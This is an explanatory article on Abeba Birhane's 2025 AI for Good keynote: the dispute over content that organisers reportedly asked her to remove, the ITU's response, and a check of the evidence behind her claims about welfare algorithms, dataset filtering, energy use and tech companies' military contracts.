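# Abeba Birhane's keynote at the 2025 AI for Good summit and the dispute over removed content

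## The AI for Good summit and the invitation to Birhane

On 8 July 2025 Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly United Nations conference on artificial intelligence in Geneva. By her account, the organisers told her about two hours beforehand to cut references to Gaza, Palestine, Israel, genocide and named technology companies, or withdraw. Birhane calls this censorship. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the summit, replied that speakers are welcome to share their personal views. It did not deny demanding the cuts, according to Coda Story, an online magazine that ran a shortened version of Birhane's account. The dispute is therefore mostly about why a UN agency would make such a request, and whether the technology companies at its summit influenced it.

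### The ITU and its summit

The ITU dates from 1865, when it dealt with the telegraph. Today it coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards, and describes itself as the UN agency for digital technologies. Unusually for a UN body, its members include companies, universities and other organisations as well as states. It has 194 member states and over 1,000 other members, according to the ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025), a notice it sent to journalists on 16 June.

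The Swiss government co-convenes the summit, and over 50 UN partners support it. The XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions, co-convened an early edition, which had 20 UN agencies as partners, according to Devex's *Artificial intelligence for good sees development applications*. The organisers still want to find practical uses of AI that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on poverty, hunger, health, peace and other issues that UN members set for 2030. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*, a programme overview from a Geneva observatory of digital policy, describes the summit as the main event of a platform that holds weekly sessions all year.

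The 2025 summit ran from 8 to 11 July at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre, with two days of talks, a day on AI governance and a day on technical standards. In *UN summit confronts AI's dawn of wonders and warnings*, an article for the UN's own news service, Mishra (2025) called it the UN's flagship platform on AI. It was also a trade fair, and those present included ministers, standards engineers and people selling robots. The ITU advertised 20,000 square metres of exhibition space with over 100 live demonstrations, a contest for start-ups, a festival of short films made with AI and a concert by a K-pop band.

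The ITU gave no separate attendance figure for the AI summit. In its closing press release, the agency (ITU, 2025) counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, but that total also covers the WSIS+20 High-Level Event, a meeting on digital cooperation that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society and was held in the same hall that week. A year later, the ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) again combined the two events, reporting over 12,000 people from 177 countries.

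### Birhane's work before the summit

Birhane came to AI from cognitive science. About halfway through her doctorate, she became more interested in examining AI systems that affect people's lives, she told the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, in *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity*. She went on to specialise in auditing training data. A model that generates pictures learns from an enormous collection of images and captions, most of it copied from the web, and an auditor examines what that collection contains. Birhane and her co-authors published a series of such audits between 2021 and 2023. They include *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* and *Into the LAIONs Den*, which examines hateful content in LAION, a family of public image-and-caption collections that developers have used to train image generators.

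Birhane has studied the researchers as well as the data. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), she and her colleagues reported that the share of papers with an author from a big technology company had risen from 11% to 58%. She had therefore published findings on corporate influence over AI three years before she criticized it in her keynote.

By 2025 she also had considerable official standing. She had founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where she is an assistant professor, and had served on the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, according to the biography in *AI for Good*, an interview with her from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. According to Research Ireland's *Global influence in the mission for accountability in AI*, Ireland's government had put her on its AI Advisory Council, and *Time* magazine had listed her among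 the most influential people in AI in 2023.

Birhane's views on the summit's theme were already public. A UN website carries the slides of a presentation dated 5 March 2024, *AI For Good* (Birhane, 2024), which she subtitled "Let Them Eat LLMs?" (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots). She argued that the more socially complex a problem is, the less well machine learning captures it, because machine learning finds patterns in past data and freezes them. She described the field as run for profit, with a handful of corporations holding outsized influence, and listed exploited labour and "borderline illegal" data practices among its foundations.

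In the second half of that presentation, Birhane used the UN's own figures to argue against the idea of AI for good. She quoted the 2023 progress report on the Sustainable Development Goals, in which the UN found progress weak on more than half of the targets and stalled or reversed on another 30%. For each of the first five goals, she also quoted the UN's proposed remedy: social protection against poverty, coordinated policy on hunger, investment in health systems, money for schools, and political leadership on gender equality. The closest these passages come to mentioning AI is a reference to "digital transformation" in schools. She concluded that technosolutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as if technology could solve them, draws attention and money away from root causes. She accepted that there could be a true "AI for good", but only if indigenous peoples build,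 control and own it for their own needs.

Anyone at the ITU who had looked through those slides could have expected Birhane to attack the summit's premise and the power of a few large companies, but not to talk about Gaza, because the text of the slides doesn't mention the war or military contracts.

### How the invitation came about

This account of the invitation comes from Birhane's interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* two days after the talk, published from Geneva as *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025). Birhane said the summit's organisers invite her every year for a panel or a fireside chat, meaning an on-stage interview, and she declines because it does not seem worth her time. "This year, the only reason I accepted is because it's a keynote speech," she said. A keynote would let her reach people who, in her view, needed to hear the message. It would also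 let her decide what to show them, which a panellist answering a moderator's questions mostly cannot do. On the morning of 8 July, one of the alternatives the organisers offered her was a fireside chat without slides, a format she had declined in previous years.

Some months later, on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane gave a second, more hopeful reason. She knew people from the ITU through her time on the UN advisory body and assumed they knew her opinions, so she thought their offer of the main stage might mean they were starting to make room for people who challenge them. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, posted on her lab's website, likewise recalled hoping that the invitation was the start of some self-reflection. Both recollections date from after the dispute and may have been influenced by it. The simpler reason, that she wanted the platform, is probably enough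 to explain why she accepted.

The public record broadly supports this. The ITU's June notice listed Birhane among the summit's featured speakers, directly below Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. It described her as a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The ITU's programme listed her talk for twenty minutes on the main stage, Centre Stage, from 10:45 on the opening morning. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, was scheduled straight after her in a session on the downsides of AI agents for their users, which suggests that the organisers of that morning's schedule had no general objection to critics.

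Birhane's title was "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism", and the published abstract was blunt. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* has the full text. In it Birhane observed that humanitarian bodies, philanthropies and "tech monopolies" alike had taken up the cause of AI for social good, and she made three charges against the systems they promote:

- they fail to do what their makers claim;
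- they encode Eurocentrism, inequity and injustice;
- their makers build them through capitalist, extractive and "borderline illegal" practices.

Birhane said she would ask who defines "good", who benefits, and which structural problems are not addressed. The ITU published the opening lines, including the phrase "tech monopolies", in its own programme.

Birhane says she sent the abstract more than a month before the summit and the slides a week before. If she is right about the abstract, the ITU had it by about 8 June and then advertised her as a featured speaker on 16 June. It is therefore hard to argue that the general content of the talk surprised the agency.

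Birhane has written that, from the title and abstract, it would not be difficult to guess what she planned to address. That seems only partly right, because the abstract names no company, country or war, and a reader could fairly have expected a talk about biased datasets and overblown claims, much like the one from March 2024. The organisers would have learned about the Gaza content from the slides, so the date they received the slides counts most against them. On Birhane's timeline, they had a week to object and waited until the morning of the talk. She has called this unprofessional and asked why it happened at the last possible moment in an event that otherwise ran very efficiently.

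### The week before the summit

That week was awkward for any UN conference with technology companies on its stage, because campaigners had begun to ask what part cloud computing and AI played in the war in Gaza, then in its twenty-first month. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 had killed 1,219 people in Israel. Israel's campaign in response had killed at least 57,130 people in Gaza by early July 2025, according to figures from the territory's Hamas-run health ministry that the UN considers reliable.

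Some of them addressed the summit's organisers directly in an open letter to the UN, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*. It circulated for signature in the week before the opening, in the name of AI scholars, scientists, human rights advocates and experts. The signatories wanted the UN to take a firm stand against technology companies' complicity in grave violations of international law, and to stop legitimising an AI industry that they said enables "gross human rights abuses". They argued that companies involved in war crimes or genocide cannot be trusted to deal with global crises that they help to create. This is an objection to the summit's whole model of partnership, and it applies whether or not the products on display work. Birhane later refused to give up a slide with a very similar slogan, "No AI for War Crimes". Common Dreams recalled a year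 later that activists from the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, a Palestinian-led campaign for economic pressure on Israel, had also protested at the summit.

More damaging criticism came from within the UN system. Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. The UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, and they do not speak for the UN. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, Albanese (2025) accused companies in eight sectors, including technology, of sustaining the occupation and what she calls a genocide in Gaza. Her report came out late on 30 June, according to The New Arab's *'Lucrative' business deals help sustain Israel's Gaza campaign, UN expert says*, and she presented it to the council in Geneva on 3 July,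 five days before the summit opened in the same city.

Albanese had put out a call for evidence and received over 200 submissions, from which she built a database of about 1,000 companies and other organisations. She sent the facts behind her allegations to more than 45 of those she meant to name, and 18 replied. Her legal argument starts from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company's responsibility depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it. In a conflict, companies must take extra care to find out which of these applies. She then cited a July 2024 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found Israel's presence in the occupied territory illegal. She concluded that companies have a responsibility, on the face of it, to end all dealings connected with that presence,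 and that those who stay may be knowingly contributing to international crimes. Her extension of the opinion to private companies is contestable, because the court was setting out the duties of states and international organisations.

Albanese named several companies that Birhane would later want to show on screen. She listed Alphabet (Google's parent company), IBM, Microsoft and Amazon for technology that lets Israel track and target Palestinians, the BBC reported in *UN expert calls for companies to stop doing business with Israel*. Computer Weekly highlighted her claims that Microsoft had been integrating its products into the Israeli military since 2003, and that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, had supplied data platforms and automated decision-making systems.

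Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "legally groundless, defamatory and a flagrant abuse of office", and the United States accused Albanese of economic warfare. Israel denies committing genocide and says it is defending itself against Hamas. The BBC pointed out that only a court can determine whether a genocide has taken place, and that the International Court of Justice was still considering South Africa's case against Israel. In July 2025, a UN-appointed expert could use the word "genocide" in a UN chamber and be applauded, although no international court had yet ruled on the question.

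The companies' answers varied. Volvo, whose machines Albanese linked to the demolition of homes, told the BBC that she had relied on insufficient and partly incorrect information, and that it has limited control over how customers use its products. HD Hyundai said the equipment appeared to be second-hand. The mining company Glencore rejected every allegation as unfounded in AFP's *UN expert says firms 'profiting' from 'genocide' of Palestinians* (2025), and the shipping company Maersk disputed many of them. A communications firm speaking for Microsoft told AFP that the company had nothing to share, and neither AFP nor the BBC published a reply from Alphabet, Amazon or IBM. If Birhane's dates are right, the summit's organisers already had Birhane's slides when Albanese addressed the council.

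## What the organisers asked her to remove, and the ITU's reply

Birhane says the organisers gave her no sign of a problem with her slides until the morning of the talk. Almost everything public about that morning comes from her. She spoke to the news site Geneva Solutions and gave four other accounts: posts on the social network Bluesky; an interview with Goudarzi of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 10 July; her July blog post, *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025); and an appearance on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, recorded later that year at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival. These four accounts agree on the main events but differ on several details, including who took part.

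### The morning of 8 July

Birhane gave Goudarzi the fullest account of that morning. She received an email very early asking her to come in and rehearse, and she reached the venue just after 8:00 for a talk the ITU had scheduled for 10:45. The organisers sat her down and praised her work and her credibility as a scientist for so long that she suspected something was wrong and asked what it was. They then told her that she could not go on stage with the content on her slides.

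The organisers gave Birhane two ways to stay on the programme. She could turn the keynote into a fireside chat, which according to her blog post would have had no visuals, or she could alter the slides substantially. She chose to edit the slides because she thought it better to deliver some of her message than none. Over the next hour or so, she and the organisers went through the deck slide by slide, removing content.

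Birhane had already conceded a lot, but she refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers discussed it among themselves. She told Goudarzi they then said she could not give the talk unless she removed the image or added "hundreds of other logos", so that the slide would not incriminate those five companies in particular. In her blog post, Birhane wrote that they told her to withdraw, then reversed the decision about ten minutes later, shortly before she went on stage.

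Another speaker who was nearby had casually suggested that Birhane might talk to *The New York Times*. Birhane guesses that this worried the organisers, and that they reversed their decision because letting her speak seemed the smaller risk. The schedule would explain the reversal equally well, since withdrawing a featured speaker at that point would have left a twenty-minute gap in the opening morning, with an audience waiting.

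Birhane says in the blog post that the organisers approached her two hours before the talk, and on the podcast that it was about two and a half hours, so somewhere between 8:15 and 8:45. Either time is consistent with her arriving just after 8:00 and hearing some compliments first. But an hour of negotiation would then have ended by 9:45 at the latest, an hour before her slot, and she places the order to withdraw and its reversal close to her entrance. Perhaps the review took longer than she remembered, or there was a lot of waiting. The discrepancy is small, and to be expected from someone who says she was shaking at the time.

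None of the four accounts mentions a rule or policy that the organisers cited, or a written version of their demands. The only message Birhane describes is the email about the rehearsal. The closest thing to a stated reason is her paraphrase of the remark about incriminating particular companies.

### What she took out and what she kept

The table sets out the organisers' demands as Birhane has described them, with the outcome of each.

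| Item | What the organisers wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel | Removal | Birhane removed them |
| The word "genocide" | Replacement with "war crimes" | Birhane replaced it |
| A slide linking Meta to illegal torrenting (file-sharing) of data | Removal | Birhane removed it |
| The "No AI for War Crimes" slide with five company logos | Removal, or the addition of hundreds of other logos | Birhane kept it and showed it |
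| Names of technology companies generally | Removal | Birhane named Microsoft, Google and Meta on stage |

By her account, then, the audience did see Palantir's logo and the other four. The organisers contested that slide and lost.

Birhane's lab published the original slides, the presented slides and a marked-up version showing the cuts. The text of the presented slides matches her description. The words Gaza, Palestine, Israel and genocide do not appear in it. "War crimes" appears once, near the end, where Birhane argued that companies that enable war crimes, reverse progress on rights and democracy, and retaliate against their critics are not reliable stewards of social good. The next page has no text and is probably the disputed slide, since a picture of a slogan and some logos would not show up as text. At the corresponding point in Digital Watch's transcript of the talk, she called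 on the UN to end its partnerships with "these mentioned companies".

The typed text of the deck does not name any of the five companies, or Meta, but many of the slides consist of a heading and a picture, and the pictures may contain the names. The typed text is therefore not enough to establish whether the organisers succeeded in removing them. On four consecutive pages, the only typed text is the heading "Glaring accountability gap". In the talk, Birhane referred to Microsoft's claims about its good works "as I highlighted here", which may refer to a picture on a slide.

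The presented slides also kept a lot of harsh criticism, including Birhane's material on AI products that fail to do what their makers claim, bias in training data, badly paid data workers and energy use. She mentions no objection to any of it in any of the four accounts. On her last slide, she criticised the summit itself, calling for space for internal criticism and for the organisers to stop using the number of attendees as a measure of impact. If her account is complete, the organisers were willing to let a speaker attack the AI industry in general and their own event, and objected only to references to one war and to the companies she connected with it.

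The change from "genocide" to "war crimes" is the easiest of the edits to defend. Under the UN's 1948 convention, genocide means certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war, and a prosecutor can prove one without showing that intent. A cautious official could reasonably have preferred the second term while the genocide case against Israel was still before the International Court of Justice. That reasoning does not justify removing the place names. UN bodies routinely refer to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and removing the names did not make the accusation any more careful. With the names gone, she said in the talk that Microsoft had contracts with "war crime areas", which left the audience to work out which war she meant.

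By Birhane's account, the organisers had her replace "genocide" with "war crimes", yet then refused a slide that said "No AI for War Crimes". Their offer to allow the slide with hundreds of extra logos suggests that they would accept the slogan but objected to the five identifiable companies shown beneath it.

### How her accounts differ

Birhane's accounts differ most in how much of the dispute concerned companies. In the Bluesky posts that Goudarzi quoted, she listed the organisers' demands about the references to Palestine and Israel, the word "genocide" and the slide on Meta. She said the final choice was to "remove everything that names names (big tech particularly)" along with the logos, or cancel. In the interview she described the logos in detail. In the blog post, her account of the morning mentions neither the logos nor the Meta slide, and only in the closing paragraph does she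 accuse the summit of pressing her to curb criticism of Microsoft, Google and Meta. Someone who read only the blog post, or the shortened version in Coda Story, would think that the organisers' specific demands were all about Gaza.

Birhane told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the organisers did not want the logos of "their sponsors" on the slides, and she named Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Palantir. She had not described the logos as those of sponsors in her July accounts of the negotiation. The description matters because protecting sponsors is a different motive from avoiding accusing any company of a crime.

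According to the podcast transcript, she also said the organisers asked her to replace "genocide" with "war". The replacement was almost certainly "war crimes", which appears in all the July accounts and on the slides she presented. The transcript is machine-generated and full of errors, and the software may have dropped a word.

Two more serious claims appear only on the podcast. The first is about who took part. In July, Birhane wrote of ITU representatives and summit organisers, and described them to the *Bulletin* as friendly. On the podcast she recalled sitting with "three men, big men in black suits" who flicked through her slides telling her what she couldn't present, and she said that one of them was "the deputy secretary of the ITU". The closest ITU title is Deputy Secretary-General, the agency's second-highest post, but the summit's programme also listed a deputy director of the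 ITU's standardisation bureau, so the phrase doesn't reliably identify the man. If the Deputy Secretary-General did take part, this was a decision by the ITU's leadership, and it is much harder to blame a nervous events team.

The other claim is that the organisers warned her not to say the words Palestine, Gaza or Israel on stage. Everything she described in July concerned her slides. A ban on spoken words goes further, because it would have stopped her from saying aloud what she had deleted from her slides. Birhane said that her talk was a bit incoherent because she had to be careful about her wording, and none of the three words appears in Digital Watch's transcript, which lacks the opening minutes. A warning would explain both, but she may also have avoided the words because she had just spent an hour taking them out of her slides and did not want another argument.

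Claims that first appear months later are hard to assess. Birhane may have held back the official's rank in July out of caution, or the *Bulletin* may have cut it, since Goudarzi condensed the interview for length. People also retell bad experiences in stronger terms as time passes. The July versions deserve more weight where they conflict with the podcast. Details that appear only in the podcast may well be true, but they rest on a single late recollection. Her account does not flatter her, which counts in her favour. She says she usually compromises far less than she did that morning, and that in retrospect she would have refused to give the talk.

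### The ITU's reply

Coda Story published the ITU's response at the end of the shortened blog post, which the news aggregator Ground News dates to 24 July in its listing, *AI, the UN and the performance of virtue* (2025). The ITU told the magazine that every speaker is "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's place in society. The editors added that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told them that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her since the talk, and that "no apologies have been issued so far".

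The ITU's reply states general policy and would fit almost any version of events. The agency could truthfully say that Birhane shared her viewpoint for twenty minutes on its main stage, where she called for the UN to drop its corporate partners. But the reply does not address the slides or the order to withdraw, which were in dispute.

The ITU did not deny Birhane's account, which makes it likely that some request of this kind took place, though it tells us little about the exact terms. Public bodies often refuse to discuss their dealings with individuals, so the lack of a denial is not an admission. But Birhane had publicly accused the agency by name of something specific that had happened two weeks earlier in front of its own staff, and if she had invented the story, a flat denial would have been the obvious response. If she had sent in her slides a week ahead, as she says, the ITU also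 had a copy of the original deck and could have pointed out any misrepresentation of it.

### Press coverage and witnesses

The press coverage in July 2025 suggests more corroboration than there is. The *Bulletin* ran its piece as an interview, with no comment from the ITU. On the same day, Jefford (2025), in Geneva Solutions' newsletter *Daily Brief*, summarised an article by Maurizio Arseni, who had spoken to Birhane. The headline described the summit only as "accused of censoring criticism of Israel and big tech", but in her introduction Jefford wrote as fact that Birhane had received an unwelcome request from the organisers. The summary has no response from the ITU and no second source. Coda Story reprinted Birhane's own text. The ITU's line and the editors' observation about it are the only parts of these pieces that do not come from her.

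Birhane may have claimed more than this on the podcast. She said that journalists had picked up the story and contacted the ITU. The transcript continues with "They confirmed", followed without a break by a garbled version of Meredith Whittaker's name and the information that Whittaker was speaking next. If a sentence ends after "confirmed", Birhane was saying that the ITU had admitted the cuts to reporters; otherwise, somebody had only confirmed the order of speakers. The passage is too garbled to rely on, and the ITU's reply in Coda Story is not an admission.

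Birhane was clearer in calling Whittaker a witness, and said that the ITU "couldn't deny" what had happened because Whittaker was there. This is plausible because Whittaker was due on stage straight after her, and speakers tend to gather backstage beforehand. Whittaker could be the unnamed speaker who brought up *The New York Times*, but Birhane has not said so, or said how much of the negotiation Whittaker saw. If Whittaker arrived only for the last ten minutes, she could confirm the order to withdraw and its reversal, but not the slide-by-slide review.

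Neither the *Bulletin* nor Coda Story quoted Whittaker. Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, a sympathetic interviewer, spoke with her minutes after Birhane left the stage. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) includes a transcript, in which Cukier opens by recalling the critical presentation that the audience had just heard. Whittaker replied by talking about Signal and the security risks of AI agents, and Digital Watch's summary of the session does not mention the cuts. She may have thought that Birhane should be the one to discuss them. Birhane did not discuss them on stage either, at least in the part of her talk that survives. She closed by calling the chance to speak there "a good start".

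## The talk as given, and the evidence for the removed claims

On stage, Birhane argued that AI products often fail to do what their makers claim, and that the data and labour behind them carry existing injustices into whatever developers build. She said that using such systems on complex historical and political problems was therefore like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace". She then discussed technology companies' part in war.

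The public recording is missing the start of the talk. Birhane says five to six minutes are gone and that the organisers never told her why. The transcript from Digital Watch starts mid-argument and covers 868 seconds, about fourteen and a half minutes of a twenty-minute slot. This is consistent with her statement, but either a technical fault or a deliberate cut could have left the same gap. A deliberate cut seems unlikely, because her harshest lines come near the end and are all in the recording. Judging by the presented slides, the missing minutes dealt with the fashion for AI for good, the UN's slow progress on its development goals, and early examples of disappointing AI products.

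Those examples are more dated than the rest of the talk. They include an Australian regulator's trial of AI summaries in early 2024 and other tests published in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The first example on the recording is also doubtful. Birhane said Builder.ai, a start-up that had collapsed weeks earlier, used "thousands of engineers from India" behind a product it sold as autonomous. Former engineers at the company told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in June 2025 that no such workforce had posed as its AI.

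### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Birhane's most useful example is a welfare algorithm whose developers, she said, "did everything right". Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers did. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. These details come from *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

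The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained it on an unusual sample of 3,400 past investigations. The city had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

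The city also had to decide what "fair" meant, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on the choice. Amsterdam wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it, so by this measure it was biased against foreigners. But it also flagged a larger share of foreigners overall, 53.0% against 34.6%. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the foreigners (17.7 ÷ 53.0) and 40% of the Dutch (13.7 ÷ 34.6), so by this second measure it was biased against Dutch citizens. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps makes another worse.

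The city tried to close the first gap by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and it did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The gap by nationality almost closed, but the model became less fair to parents. In 2023 the city ran the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the nationality bias returned in the opposite direction.

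| Who or what did the flagging | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, 2022 | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000 by then, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff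 at judging which applications to investigate.

Birhane told the summit that the algorithm failed because it could not tackle "inherently social issues". The evidence for this is mixed. Part of the failure looks like an ordinary engineering problem. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold score for flagging people too low, which it could easily have changed, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. Nobody has given such a simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The city then went back to caseworkers, whose bias was much the same as the pilot's, so the discrimination continued.

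The city can also be criticized for going ahead over the objections of its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city had accepted some of the council's suggestions, but the council objected to the purpose of the system, which probably supports Birhane's case against technosolutionism better than the pilot figures do. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, was open to using an algorithm on a different social problem, and asked why the city didn't build one to find people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied.

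### The C4 word filter and dialect bias

Birhane's other detailed example was about how developers clean training data. Google researchers assembled the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4 ("CIFOR" in the transcript), a huge collection of web text for training language models. They deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which Birhane said on Computer Says Maybe had over 400 entries. The list was originally drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

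Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined documents that this step had removed. They sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by topic and found that only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, ahead of those that mentioned race or ethnicity.

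The auditors then estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Birhane reported this result fairly, but the filter explains less of the imbalance than these percentages suggest. African American English made up only 0.07% of the remaining documents, and based on the removal rates, it would have made up about 0.11% without the filter. Most of the shortage must come from the original crawl, or from the dialect model failing to recognize African American English outside tweets.

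*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that data filters still remove African American English disproportionately and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

To show how such data affects a finished model, Birhane cited a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues. They gave models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English, and the models associated the African American English versions with words such as "lazy" and "dirty". Those models have since been replaced, but newer tests have found similar bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured standard English,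 and the gap generally grew when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits.

In the most recent test, Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured how likely ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, were to follow a sentence with words like "shady" or "reliable" when judging a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative words than standard American English, but the effects were small, only modestly larger than those of swapping trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Neither group tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the bias remains in those.

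### The energy and emissions figures

Birhane gave the wrong source for a forecast of data centres' energy use and misdescribed it. She told the audience that, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres would consume about 4.5% of "global energy needs", and called this a conservative, best-case estimate. Her slide correctly cites "Patel et al., 2024". Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that data centres would use 4.5% of global energy generation by 2030. This was their main estimate, not a best case, and they criticised the IEA for underestimating demand. They were also writing about electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy the world uses, so "energy needs" makes the share sound several times larger than it is.

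The IEA's own projection was lower. When Birhane spoke, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Only the agency's fastest-growth scenario came close to her number, with 4.4% in 2035. The 2030 estimate has changed little since. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts it at 950 terawatt-hours, and the agency's World Energy Outlook put it at 1,000 in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

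She also said that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta emit about 662% more carbon dioxide than they officially report. That number comes from a *Guardian* analysis, which her slide cites through Landymore's *AI Datacenters More Than 600 Percent Worse for Environment*. The figure covers only emissions from 2020 to 2022 at data centres that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple owned.

The gap arises from two ways of counting. Companies usually publish "market-based" emissions, which they can lower by buying certificates for renewable energy, even if it is generated elsewhere. "Location-based" emissions reflect the power the local grid supplies. For 2022, Microsoft's data centres emitted 280,782 tonnes by the first method and 6.1 million by the second. Birhane was right that the official numbers make the companies look cleaner than they are, but "under-report" suggests they hid emissions,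 when most of the difference comes from an accounting method the rules allow.

### The political case that survived the cuts

Birhane still ended the talk by attacking companies by name. She contrasted Microsoft's claims to promote fundamental rights with its work for governments "that are enabling war crimes". She accused Google of the same hypocrisy and said it had scrapped diversity initiatives. She also said companies had fired people for pointing this out. In April 2024, Google did dismiss dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel, though it said they had disrupted colleagues' work.

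Birhane called for the UN and its members to end their partnerships with the companies. In the transcript she breaks off to say "thank you", presumably because some of the audience were applauding. Her other demand was that governments regulate cloud services as dual-use technology, a category for goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters of such goods often need a government licence. Under a similar rule, a company might need approval before renting computing power to a foreign defence ministry, but Birhane did not explain how this would work.

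### The evidence for what she removed

Birhane told Goudarzi that everything she presented either had ample empirical evidence or was already in the public domain. She considered the war relevant to the summit because one of the UN's development goals concerns peace and justice. Her defence is mostly right, but a public claim isn't necessarily proven, and some of the removed claims have stronger evidence than others.

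The word "genocide" had serious but contested backing in July 2025. Amnesty International had concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, and Albanese had used the word at the UN that July. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice had ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, without deciding whether any had occurred. The backing grew stronger soon after the talk, when a UN commission of inquiry concluded on 16 September 2025 that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, with intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Israel's foreign ministry called the report "distorted and false". The commission is a panel of independent experts, not a court, and South Africa's case against Israel is still pending at the International Court of Justice.

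Birhane's claims about Microsoft have held up best. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI services rose steeply after the attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft confirmed in May that it supplied cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company investigated, found evidence for parts of the story, and in September cut off some services to a unit of the ministry.

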